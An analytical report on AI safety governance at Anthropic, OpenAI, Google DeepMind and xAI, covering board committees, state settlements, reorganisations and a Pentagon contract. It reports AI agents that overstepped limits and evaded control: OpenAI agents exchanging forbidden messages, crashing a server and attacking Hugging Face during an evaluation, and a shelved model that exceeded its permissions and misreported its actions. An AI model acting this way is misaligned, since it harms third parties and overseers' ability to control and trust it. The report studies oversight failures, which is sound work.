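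The trustees are most likely to have made a formal decision during the preparations for the public offering. loops describes the trust as electing four directors before the offering, without mentioning any need for a committee's consent. If the new condition on the seventh seat took away part of an existing right, Delaware law would normally have required a separate vote of the Class T share, which the trust holds. The trustees would then have had to agree to weaken their own position. They may have thought this worthwhile to keep other investors from gaining control, or they may have received something in return. Neither their reasons nor any terms they asked for are publicly known.

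On the day of the offering, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise goes further than the company's written policy has since February, and thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone. If Amodei later decides that competition makes waiting pointless, the trustees could try to hold him to his promise, but their three directors would need a fourth vote.

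## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024–2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a launch itself, whereas Anthropic's trustees can affect one only by persuading or replacing directors. The SSC is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Since October 2025, its powers have rested partly on agreements with California and Delaware. Its hardest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal evaluation. The public still doesn't know whether the committee had heard about the warning signs.

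### From recommendations to a power to delay

OpenAI's board formed the committee on May 28, 2024, the same month both leaders of the Superalignment team left. Bret Taylor chaired it, joined by fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other five members were senior employees: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine original members, including Altman, therefore worked for the company. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June when he became a director.

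This committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days. Its members included the people who ran those processes, which made some sense for this task, but it meant that they were reviewing their own work and that Altman was helping to decide how closely the board should watch him.

In September 2024 OpenAI re-formed the committee without Altman. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. The nonprofit's directors set out the committee's authority in a unanimous written consent, a resolution that every director signs instead of voting at a meeting. Altman was a director by then, so he would have had to sign it.

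According to OpenAI's *update on safety and security practices*, the new committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a new reasoning model, and would keep receiving reports on tests of current and future models and on monitoring after release. The committee would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had lacked a dependable source of such information. However, a board resolution gave the committee its powers, and the board could have withdrawn them with another resolution.

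### The settlement with California and Delaware

Three months later OpenAI proposed a structure that would have left the committee with little to oversee. The company would have controlled its own operations, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the nonprofit's role under that plan to a minority shareholder's.

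Two state officials could object, because attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, and the two states dropped their objections late that October in return for about 20 commitments.

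The Foundation alone now appoints the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and it can remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The commitments on safety are more precise and appear in paragraphs 8 to 14 and 21 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware obtained similar terms.

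Directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh its public purpose against shareholders' interests. Under paragraph 8, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and must disregard stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, which is difficult to change. But it applies to directors, not to the researchers and vice presidents who make most of a company's everyday safety decisions.

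Paragraph 9 keeps the committee in the nonprofit and confirms its authority from September 2024, including oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment". The nonprofit and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. "Effective" could mean that OpenAI must wait for the committee's consent before a launch, or only that the committee hears about the launch early enough to object and OpenAI may treat silence as consent. In the earlier launch example, whether the model went out on Monday depended on which meaning applied.

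Paragraph 11 allows the committee to require safeguards or halt a release when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". In the launch example, the committee could hold the model back because the tests conflicted, without deciding which to believe. It could do so even if the chief executive objected that OpenAI had followed its own framework. Paragraph 12 is a general promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others, and gives the committee no specific task.

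Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the company. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety and security. Paragraph 10 doesn't entitle him to hear about problems that executives don't report to the board.

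Under paragraph 13, the company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research, models and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. The nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable, and the company can't end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. Few of the safety bodies described so far had anything similar. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team computing power, for example, but the team had no way to enforce the promise.

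Paragraphs 14 and 21 address the overlap between the two boards, which have almost the same members. Within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides the chair had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Directors who serve on both must attend yearly training on their duties to each, given by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. It is a little strange for a company employee to teach directors to put the nonprofit's mission first, although the outside lawyers should help.

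The agreement with California is also harder to change than a board resolution. Both parties must consent in writing to end it, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The nonprofit must give the state advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't say that California must approve the change.

### The unpublished documents

The memorandum refers to other documents for many of the details, and OpenAI has not published the ones that matter most to the committee.

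- **The written consent of September 15, 2024.** This is the nearest thing the committee has to a charter. It defines the authority that the settlement preserved, and it may also say how the committee votes and who can remove its members.
- **The approval-right contract.** It should show which actions need the committee's approval and what happens if the committee doesn't respond. OpenAI had to give California a copy, so state officials can presumably read it.
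- **The Support and Services Agreement.** It sets out how the nonprofit gets staff and other help from the company.

Without these texts, outsiders can't tell what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision. A model release clearly counts, but a military contract, a new training method or a decision to test a model without monitoring may or may not. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

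OpenAI could publish any clause in these documents on who must consent to a launch, since it would reveal very little to a hacker or a competitor. The company may have good reasons to keep other parts private, such as details of its security.

### Two delays and a shelved model

Most of what the public knows about the committee's work comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its questions or requests for more data before a final review had ended up delaying a model. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

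This is the best evidence that the committee has an effect. At least twice it asked a commercial company to wait, and Kolter says it met no resistance. The informal delays may matter more. Berg's study of risk managers at a bank suggested that a reviewer with the right to approve can influence how others prepare their case. Similarly, OpenAI's staff may run an extra test because they expect Kolter to ask about it.

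Still, Kolter was describing his own committee in a case against OpenAI. The passages that Not For Private Gain quotes don't identify the models, the reasons or the length of the delays, so a delay could have been two days over a missing chart or two months over a dangerous capability. He also spoke of requests, which a committee with an approval right doesn't need to make, although directors often phrase instructions politely. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

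On September 28, 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The release probably mattered to the company, which had intended to build the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. In tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking back for instructions, and it did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI announced the decision at an awkward time, the day before its annual developers' conference.

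Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. Neither Rai nor Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* identifies who did, and neither mentions the committee. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or a designee decides on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, so most likely management itself stopped the model. The committee may have influenced the decision by asking questions, or it may have learned of the decision afterwards, so we can't count this as a third delay by the committee.

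If managers did stop the model without being told to, that reflects well on OpenAI, since a company shouldn't need its overseers to catch every bad release. But the case would then not show what happens when management wants to launch and the committee doesn't. Jain also distinguished between models in general and those the company ships to users, for which it has "an extremely high bar", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

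### Warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble in the two months before the attack. The dates below come mainly from Not For Private Gain, which relied on OpenAI's incident reports, a talk by its researchers and press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages since May 12, and a team at OpenAI noticed | The team did not understand its significance, and the work went on |
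| June 27 | OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation | They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
| July 4 | The agents crashed an internal server | OpenAI patched it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations | The agents attacked Hugging Face the following weekend |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible | OpenAI then traced it to its own models |
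| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack | It said the SSC would oversee its investigation |

The people running the evaluation could presumably have switched it off at any point, and the responders could have advised them to do so on June 27. Altman and the safety and research leaders could also have ordered a halt. We don't know how far up the company the warnings went. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, announced his departure days before the attack, which probably added to any confusion about who should decide.

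The committee could probably also have stopped the work. Its oversight covers model development, and suspending a dangerous test looks like one of the "mitigation measures" it can require. But the memorandum expressly mentions halting only a release. An executive who wanted to continue could have argued that the committee had no power over an internal evaluation, and the documents that might settle the argument are unpublished.

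The committee could use any such power only if it knew about the problem. The two weeks between June 27 and the weekend of the attack were long enough for even part-time directors to hold a call. But Kolter's right to information depends on what reaches the company's board. If the responders treated what happened on June 27 as a routine technical matter, OpenAI could have given him every document he was entitled to, and he still would not have learned about it.

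OpenAI has not publicly explained what, if anything, the committee heard before the attack. In September, Not For Private Gain asked for an account of when OpenAI informed the committee about each incident and how the committee responded. Without that account, we can't tell whether the committee failed to act or never had the chance. Either would be a serious criticism, but the committee may need new members if it knew and did nothing, whereas it needs staff and a reporting rule if it didn't know.

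In OpenAI's defence, hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Experimental agents often behave strangely, and a company that stopped a test after every odd result would do very little research. A single alert in May may not have deserved a director's attention.

But the alerts kept coming, and one employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". NASA's managers had made a similar mistake with the foam that kept falling off the space shuttle. By July 7, OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicate when they shouldn't have, linked suspicious activity to an evaluation, and watched the agents crash a server. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these evaluations, so the staff had less information than usual to judge whether it was safe to resume.

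A reporting rule might have helped. OpenAI could require staff to tell the committee's chair within a day whenever a model gets around its restrictions, and to get the chair's agreement before restarting the test. This would delay some harmless experiments, but someone with no responsibility for the research schedule would see all the incidents together.

The commitments of October 2025 also may not have covered the executives whose decisions they needed to constrain. Executives had reportedly answered the earlier warning about monitoring by pointing to the release schedule. A director who gave that answer while deciding a safety matter could well violate the rule in paragraph 8. An executive who isn't a director could give it without breaking that rule, though the board would still be responsible for how it supervised the executive.

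It was reasonable to have the committee oversee the investigation, since the alternative was to leave it to the executives whose departments were involved. But the investigation should also examine whether the committee's own members received warnings and let the tests continue, and the committee was less suited to overseeing that than an inquiry into OpenAI's staff.

### Part-time members and borrowed staff

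Critics had worried about the committee's resources since the settlement. Its members are part-time directors with other jobs, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the ones it announced were mostly for grantmaking and general operations. It also had not appointed a chief executive.

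The nonprofit had been small for years. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 the nonprofit promised to give away at least $1 billion over the next year and began looking for an executive director to oversee the grants. This charitable programme is large, but it does not help Kolter review technical reports.

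Taylor, who chairs both boards, defended the division of labour at the Musk trial. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called the company "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Building a second research laboratory to check the first would be wasteful, and Not For Private Gain agrees that the nonprofit isn't designed for such research. But Taylor's description leaves out the nonprofit's job of overseeing the company's safety. Without running any experiments, a few analysts who worked only for the committee could help a great deal by reading the test results, following up on incidents and warning Kolter when a summary was more favourable than the data justified.

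The company's safety teams brief the committee, and paragraph 13 lets the nonprofit borrow more help, so OpenAI can also argue that the committee doesn't need its own employees. This gives the committee access to people who know the models well, but those people still depend on the company's executives for their pay and promotion. An employee who thinks a vice president has misled the committee would have to tell a few directors and then go back to working for that vice president.

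Paragraph 13 of the memorandum obliges the company to provide what the nonprofit reasonably requests, and it doesn't mention the committee. Critics sometimes overstate their legal case. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a review published a year after the settlement, states that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. The lack of staff is harder to blame on the company alone, because the nonprofit's board makes the final decision about what the nonprofit needs. If the committee has no publicly known staff, the board either didn't ask for any or hasn't disclosed them.

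The complaint that members serve part-time is weaker, because most directors have other jobs and full-time ones might come to depend on OpenAI for their income. The outside assessors who began working inside OpenAI in November could make the committee less dependent on company staff if they report to it directly. But somebody would still have to read their findings and press OpenAI to respond.

### Overlapping boards and the second independent seat

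In the summer of 2026, Kolter was the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards in July. Not For Private Gain complained in its September report that OpenAI still hadn't chosen the second nonprofit-only director it had promised the states.

That complaint became out of date on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. He can attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Paragraph 14 refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, which might have meant someone already on the board in 2025, but even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

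Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, led OpenAI's alignment work from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop methods for training language models with human feedback and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. He is therefore another part-time member, but he can question OpenAI's researchers about their methods without needing those methods explained to him.

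In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid progress could lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He called his decision to join neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and said that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can check. The same standard applies to his committee, but outsiders mostly can't check its results.

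The *OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The timing looks convenient, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have found a less demanding expert, and the Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano also has some influence beyond his vote, because it would be very embarrassing for OpenAI if he resigned over an ignored warning.

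Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on the company's board as well. Because they attend the company's meetings, they know more about it than the outside directors did in 2023. But if the nonprofit needed to overrule the company, they would have to reverse a decision that they had approved, or at least allowed, as company directors. They could also be unable to use their strongest power, replacing the company's directors, because they would mostly be removing themselves from the company's board.

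According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors in September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, is also a major customer. Vélez and Vince run banks that buy from OpenAI. The settlement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides which ones qualify. These ties make it harder for outsiders to trust a close decision, though they don't show that anyone has put money ahead of safety, and customers have their own reasons to dislike a dangerous product.

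Even Kolter and Christiano serve a nonprofit with a large financial interest in the company. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the settlement, and it will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the committee favour speed. The risk is probably smaller for a director who doesn't personally profit, but a long delay to an important model could still reduce the money available for curing diseases. Training under paragraph 21 can remind directors to whom they owe their duties, but it can't remove this conflict.

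OpenAI had also promised the states a public report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The memorandum doesn't give an exact date, though critics expected the first report around the end of October 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one. The report would be an obvious place for OpenAI to disclose when the committee delayed a model, how many people work for it and what it knew about the incidents before July. OpenAI met one of its commitments by naming a new director, but outsiders would need this kind of information to judge whether the committee was doing its job.

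### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The state relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which deals with conduct that endangers the public. The complaint's title page doesn't cite the settlement that Bonta's office had signed a year earlier.

The California Attorney General alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs over several weeks that the agents had escaped. The state also claims that OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled such experiments. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than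 80 times during testing.

Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI has told the state. Bonta had served the company with an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state alleges that OpenAI responded with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, a state with subpoena powers has had trouble getting the kind of information that a committee of part-time directors needs. The committee has a better claim to it, however, because its members are inside the company and OpenAI can't treat them as opponents in a lawsuit.

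OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misbehaviour, and had published technical and independent reports. He also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. OpenAI did publish far more about the attack than companies usually reveal about a security failure. The state's complaint could still be right, because a detailed report on one incident doesn't cover the other 80.

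The state wants civil penalties in addition to the court order and the surrender of profits described earlier. Any money from the Foundation would come from a charity whose assets Bonta is also supposed to protect, so the order to change OpenAI's practices may be the more useful remedy. When the Associated Press reported on the case on November 17, the state had just filed its complaint, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

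Because the Foundation is a defendant, the case could reveal what the committee knew. The state's lawyers could ask for the committee's minutes and question its members under oath. Musk's lawsuit similarly led Kolter to describe the two delays. Christiano could be an awkward witness for the defence because the complaint repeats word for word his warning about losing control of AI, and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees.

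## Safety teams inside parent companies: Google DeepMind and xAI, 2023–2026

Google DeepMind is a unit of Google and has no equivalent of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trust. Google can change who runs DeepMind and which department its safety staff belong to, and it did both in August and September 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also had a parent company since SpaceX bought it in February 2026, but Musk runs both companies.

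### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, two years after ending DeepMind's bid for independence, Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, an AI group in its own research division. Google announced that the new unit would help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis, who became chief executive of the combined unit, gave his staff much the same reason in *Announcing Google DeepMind*.

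Since the merger, Google has had more to lose when anyone at DeepMind holds back a model. The laboratory now builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI features of its search engine. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, and Hassabis was calling his laboratory "the AI engine room of Google". A safety body that delays a Gemini model can also delay products across the company.

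Google also reorganized Responsible Innovation, a small team of safety reviewers that checked projects against the company's AI principles. In 2022 the team joined global affairs, the division that deals with governments and public policy. Some people feared that it would then lean towards protecting Google, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. By January 2024 the team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it. A spokesperson promised the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

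That April, Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division to DeepMind. It said in *Building for our AI future* that it did this to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently put other responsibility staff in its central Trust and Safety team.

### Three councils

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In a filing to the OECD, Google describes "early warning" tests that should alert it before a model reaches one of these levels. Google may also use outside evaluators, but it decides when their expertise is needed.

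Under the February 2025 version of the framework, staff write a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and a corporate governance body must review and approve the plan. Google gives three councils as examples of such a body and describes two of them further on Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page.

| Council | Named leaders | Published role |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Evaluates DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations against the AI principles and advises teams |
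| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Works on extreme risks from future AGI and periodically reviews how Google applies the framework |
| Google Trust & Safety Compliance Council | None in the framework | Can review and approve response plans |

Under the February 2025 framework, if a model has reached a critical level for misuse, Google also may not make it generally available until the appropriate body finds the safety case adequate. On paper, that body has an approval right, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend. But Google DeepMind's website describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as "advising and partnering with" the teams that build the models. The two descriptions are compatible if the council advises on most projects and approves a few, though Google hasn't explained when it does each.

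Google can also influence when the "generally available" rule applies, because it chooses the label for each release. In March 2025 it let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, weeks before it published the first report on the model's safety tests, though it may well have finished its internal review in time. Google later extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research, which a rule about launches doesn't cover.

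Neither the framework nor the website lists the councils' other members or explains how they vote. Outsiders also can't tell who may overturn a refusal. In the earlier launch example, Google's testers would put their conflicting results on biological weapons into the safety case, and a council would have to judge it by Monday. If the council refused, no published rule would stop an executive from taking the case to another council or appointing new members, or require anyone to tell the board of Alphabet, Google's parent. The Advanced Technology Review Council, the group of senior executives that was supposed to review DeepMind's work in 2021, isn't among the framework's three examples, and Google may have replaced it.

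### Hassabis becomes chair

On August 5, 2026, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind. Hassabis became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and the laboratory no longer has its own chief executive.

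A chair usually leads a board, but neither man mentioned a board in his message. Pichai wrote that Hassabis would be "advising across models and research", so Hassabis appears to have an advisory role at the laboratory he founded. Neither man mentioned the safety councils or said who would settle a disagreement between the councils and Kavukcuoglu.

*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing some of its separation from Alphabet. One called it a small step in a gradual trend. A Google spokesperson disputed the engineers' account and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

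Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news didn't mean much because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day. The reporting lines partly support him. Kavukcuoglu had reported directly to Pichai since June 2025, when he also became Google's chief AI architect (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025). Hassabis may therefore have given up a title that had already lost much of its power.

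Hassabis's position mattered because so little of DeepMind's independence was in writing. After the talks with Google failed, he decided to build trust with the company instead. "Safety isn't about governance structures", he said, in a remark that the DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch later quoted against him. One advantage of this approach is that a founder whom the chief executive trusts can stop a bad idea with one phone call, whereas a committee needs a meeting and a quorum. But Hassabis can't pass that trust on to his successor, who has his own relationship with Pichai and different problems to solve.

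Kavukcuoglu's most urgent problem was speed. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, Nolan reported, and Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding. Pichai wrote to the whole laboratory that "we have to accelerate all this work". A tester who wanted ten more days would therefore be asking someone whose boss had just called for faster work, though none of this shows that Kavukcuoglu cares less about safety than Hassabis did.

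### The responsibility team leaves the laboratory

Three weeks later, staff learned that DeepMind's AI responsibility team of about 90 people would move to global affairs. The Wall Street Journal obtained the internal email, and *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. The move was part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

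Staff told managers that moving the AI safety team into global affairs would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini developers were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. Employees also worried that the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

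Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. A central team can serve Search, YouTube and Google's cloud business as well as Gemini, and can prevent four departments from each testing the same model differently. Helen King gave staff assurances about their computing, headcount and access. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an automated news summary, adds that the team will keep using DeepMind's computing resources and that the groups working on model behaviour, privacy and security will stay in DeepMind.

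Some safety and policy work was already combined before the move. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president and former general counsel, oversaw its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*, but he did so inside the laboratory. Google had made the opposite argument in 2024, when it moved people into DeepMind so that they would be near the models. Both arguments are reasonable, and circumstances may have changed, but Google hasn't publicly explained why being near the models became less important.

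Reorganisations also disrupt working relationships, as Ali and colleagues' interviews with ethics workers showed. This one came at an awkward time, because Google had already begun training Gemini 4, its next flagship model, by August, and the testers changed departments while that work was under way. Little has become public since September about how the new arrangement works, and neither the staff's predictions nor King's assurances have been publicly tested.

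### Independence from the lab and access to it

There is a good case for moving safety testers out of the laboratory that builds the model, because they would no longer depend for pay and promotion on an executive with a launch date to meet. The head of global affairs may even welcome a delay, because his department would have to explain a disaster to regulators and defend the company in court. The Columbia investigators similarly recommended that the shuttle programme should not fund NASA's safety staff.

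But global affairs has interests too, because Google's policy staff try to persuade governments that the company can manage its own risks. A test suggesting that Gemini could help someone make a weapon would complicate that work, as would a study showing that heavy chatbot use harms some teenagers. A manager could weaken such a finding without suppressing it, through requests that might each sound sensible, such as for a softer summary, a longer legal review or a meeting instead of a memo.

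Distance from developers also makes it harder for testers to find out what to test. A tester who works closely with the Gemini developers may hear about a new training method early enough to design a test for it before the model is finished, while a tester in another department may just get the finished model and a form to fill in. NASA tried to avoid this by having its technical authorities work alongside each project but be paid from outside it. Google has also changed who pays its testers, but it isn't clear that they will still work as closely with the developers.

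A charter would need different protections depending on whether the testers stay in the laboratory or leave it. If they stay, someone outside the laboratory should set their budget and pay, and they should be able to appeal to someone above its head. If they leave, they need a right to test unfinished versions of a model at fixed stages, advance notice of major training runs and a reserved share of computing power. They also need a rule that policy and legal staff may comment on a finding but not edit it. In both cases, the team should be able to send its report to Alphabet's directors in its own words.

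King's assurances of computing, headcount and access are the right ones for a team that is moving away from the models, but they solve only part of the problem. Kavukcuoglu runs the unit that has the developers and most of the chips, and King can't easily make him share them if Kavukcuoglu needs them for a delayed product. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team a specific share of computing, and the team still struggled to get chips. Google could make King's assurances more durable by publishing them with numbers and naming the person who would settle disputes over them.

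### Alex Turner and the Pentagon agreement

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of War use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. DeepMind's councils apparently didn't control that decision. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned because of it in June.

Turner had spent two months trying to stop the deal. According to his public account, he organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, then DeepMind's chief scientist, to oppose it, and more than 250 of the lab's employees signed. At Turner's request, Dean also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing similar terms. Turner then proposed a body to review military uses, possibly with Dean at its head, but Dean didn't champion it. As a last attempt, Turner wrote directly to Hassabis, who told him to send the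 proposal to two senior policy staff. Turner says they left it unattended until Google signed the deal.

Turner tried a petition, a senior ally, a written proposal and a message to the chief executive, but no one at Google had to reply to any of them. Hassabis did respond, and it is normal to pass a proposal to the people responsible for the subject. A rule requiring a written decision on the proposal before Google signed might not have changed the result, but Turner would at least have learned who had rejected it and why.

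The agreement also affected what safety staff could do. In a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), Turner wrote that "Google affirms it can't veto usage" and that it had agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. If he described the terms correctly, Google's safety bodies couldn't veto uses either, because Google had given up that power. A council might spend months deciding what Gemini should refuse to do, and a customer could then ask Google to change it. A safety body's charter therefore has to cover major contracts as well as launches, because the sales department could otherwise agree to terms that remove the body's authority.

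Particle.news' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Work as 600+ Employees Urge Ban* reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied to employees that Google would keep supporting defence agencies responsibly. He said its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. "Should not" is weaker than "may not". Workers also pointed out that Google could not track what happened on secret military systems, and Kirsch called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Four months later, Google announced that the responsibility team would join Walker's organisation.

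Google's position is more defensible than its critics usually allow. In a democracy, elected governments and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and many people would be uneasy if engineers at a private company could switch off a military system because they disapproved of its use. Refusing could also harm a company, as when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms similar to Google's.

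In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Dean pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's AI principles ruled out weapons work. Google removed the ban on weapons work from its principles in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. He has since said that nothing has changed about the laboratory's principles. Turner replied that both things can't be true. Hassabis could argue that the values are the same and only the rules for applying them have changed, but an employee who wants to object to a contract needs a rule to cite.

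Other employees also protested, and more than 580 signed an open letter to Pichai. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that by August multiple employees had said publicly that they had resigned over the deal. In May, a group of DeepMind staff in London began a campaign for union recognition. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. A union would give staff a legal standing that Google's executives couldn't revoke in a reorganisation. But a British employer forced to recognise a union normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Staff would have to negotiate for a say over military contracts or safety tests, and Google could refuse.

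### xAI and SpaceX

xAI's published rules gave safety staff less authority than Google's councils have on paper. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI said it intended to appoint a "risk owner" for each major danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. It named no committee or official whose consent a release required. The framework did contain some unusually precise limits. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in xAI's tests. A number like that is harder to reinterpret than a "holistic judgment", but xAI didn't identify anyone who could insist on it if Musk wanted to launch anyway.

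CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who had led work on safety and model behaviour at xAI had recently left, so few people may have been left to try to overrule Musk. CNN also cited a source who said Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on the image generator of Grok, xAI's chatbot, though the departures may be unrelated to that. Musk's view is that safety is everyone's job, so he might not replace the people who left with another separate team.

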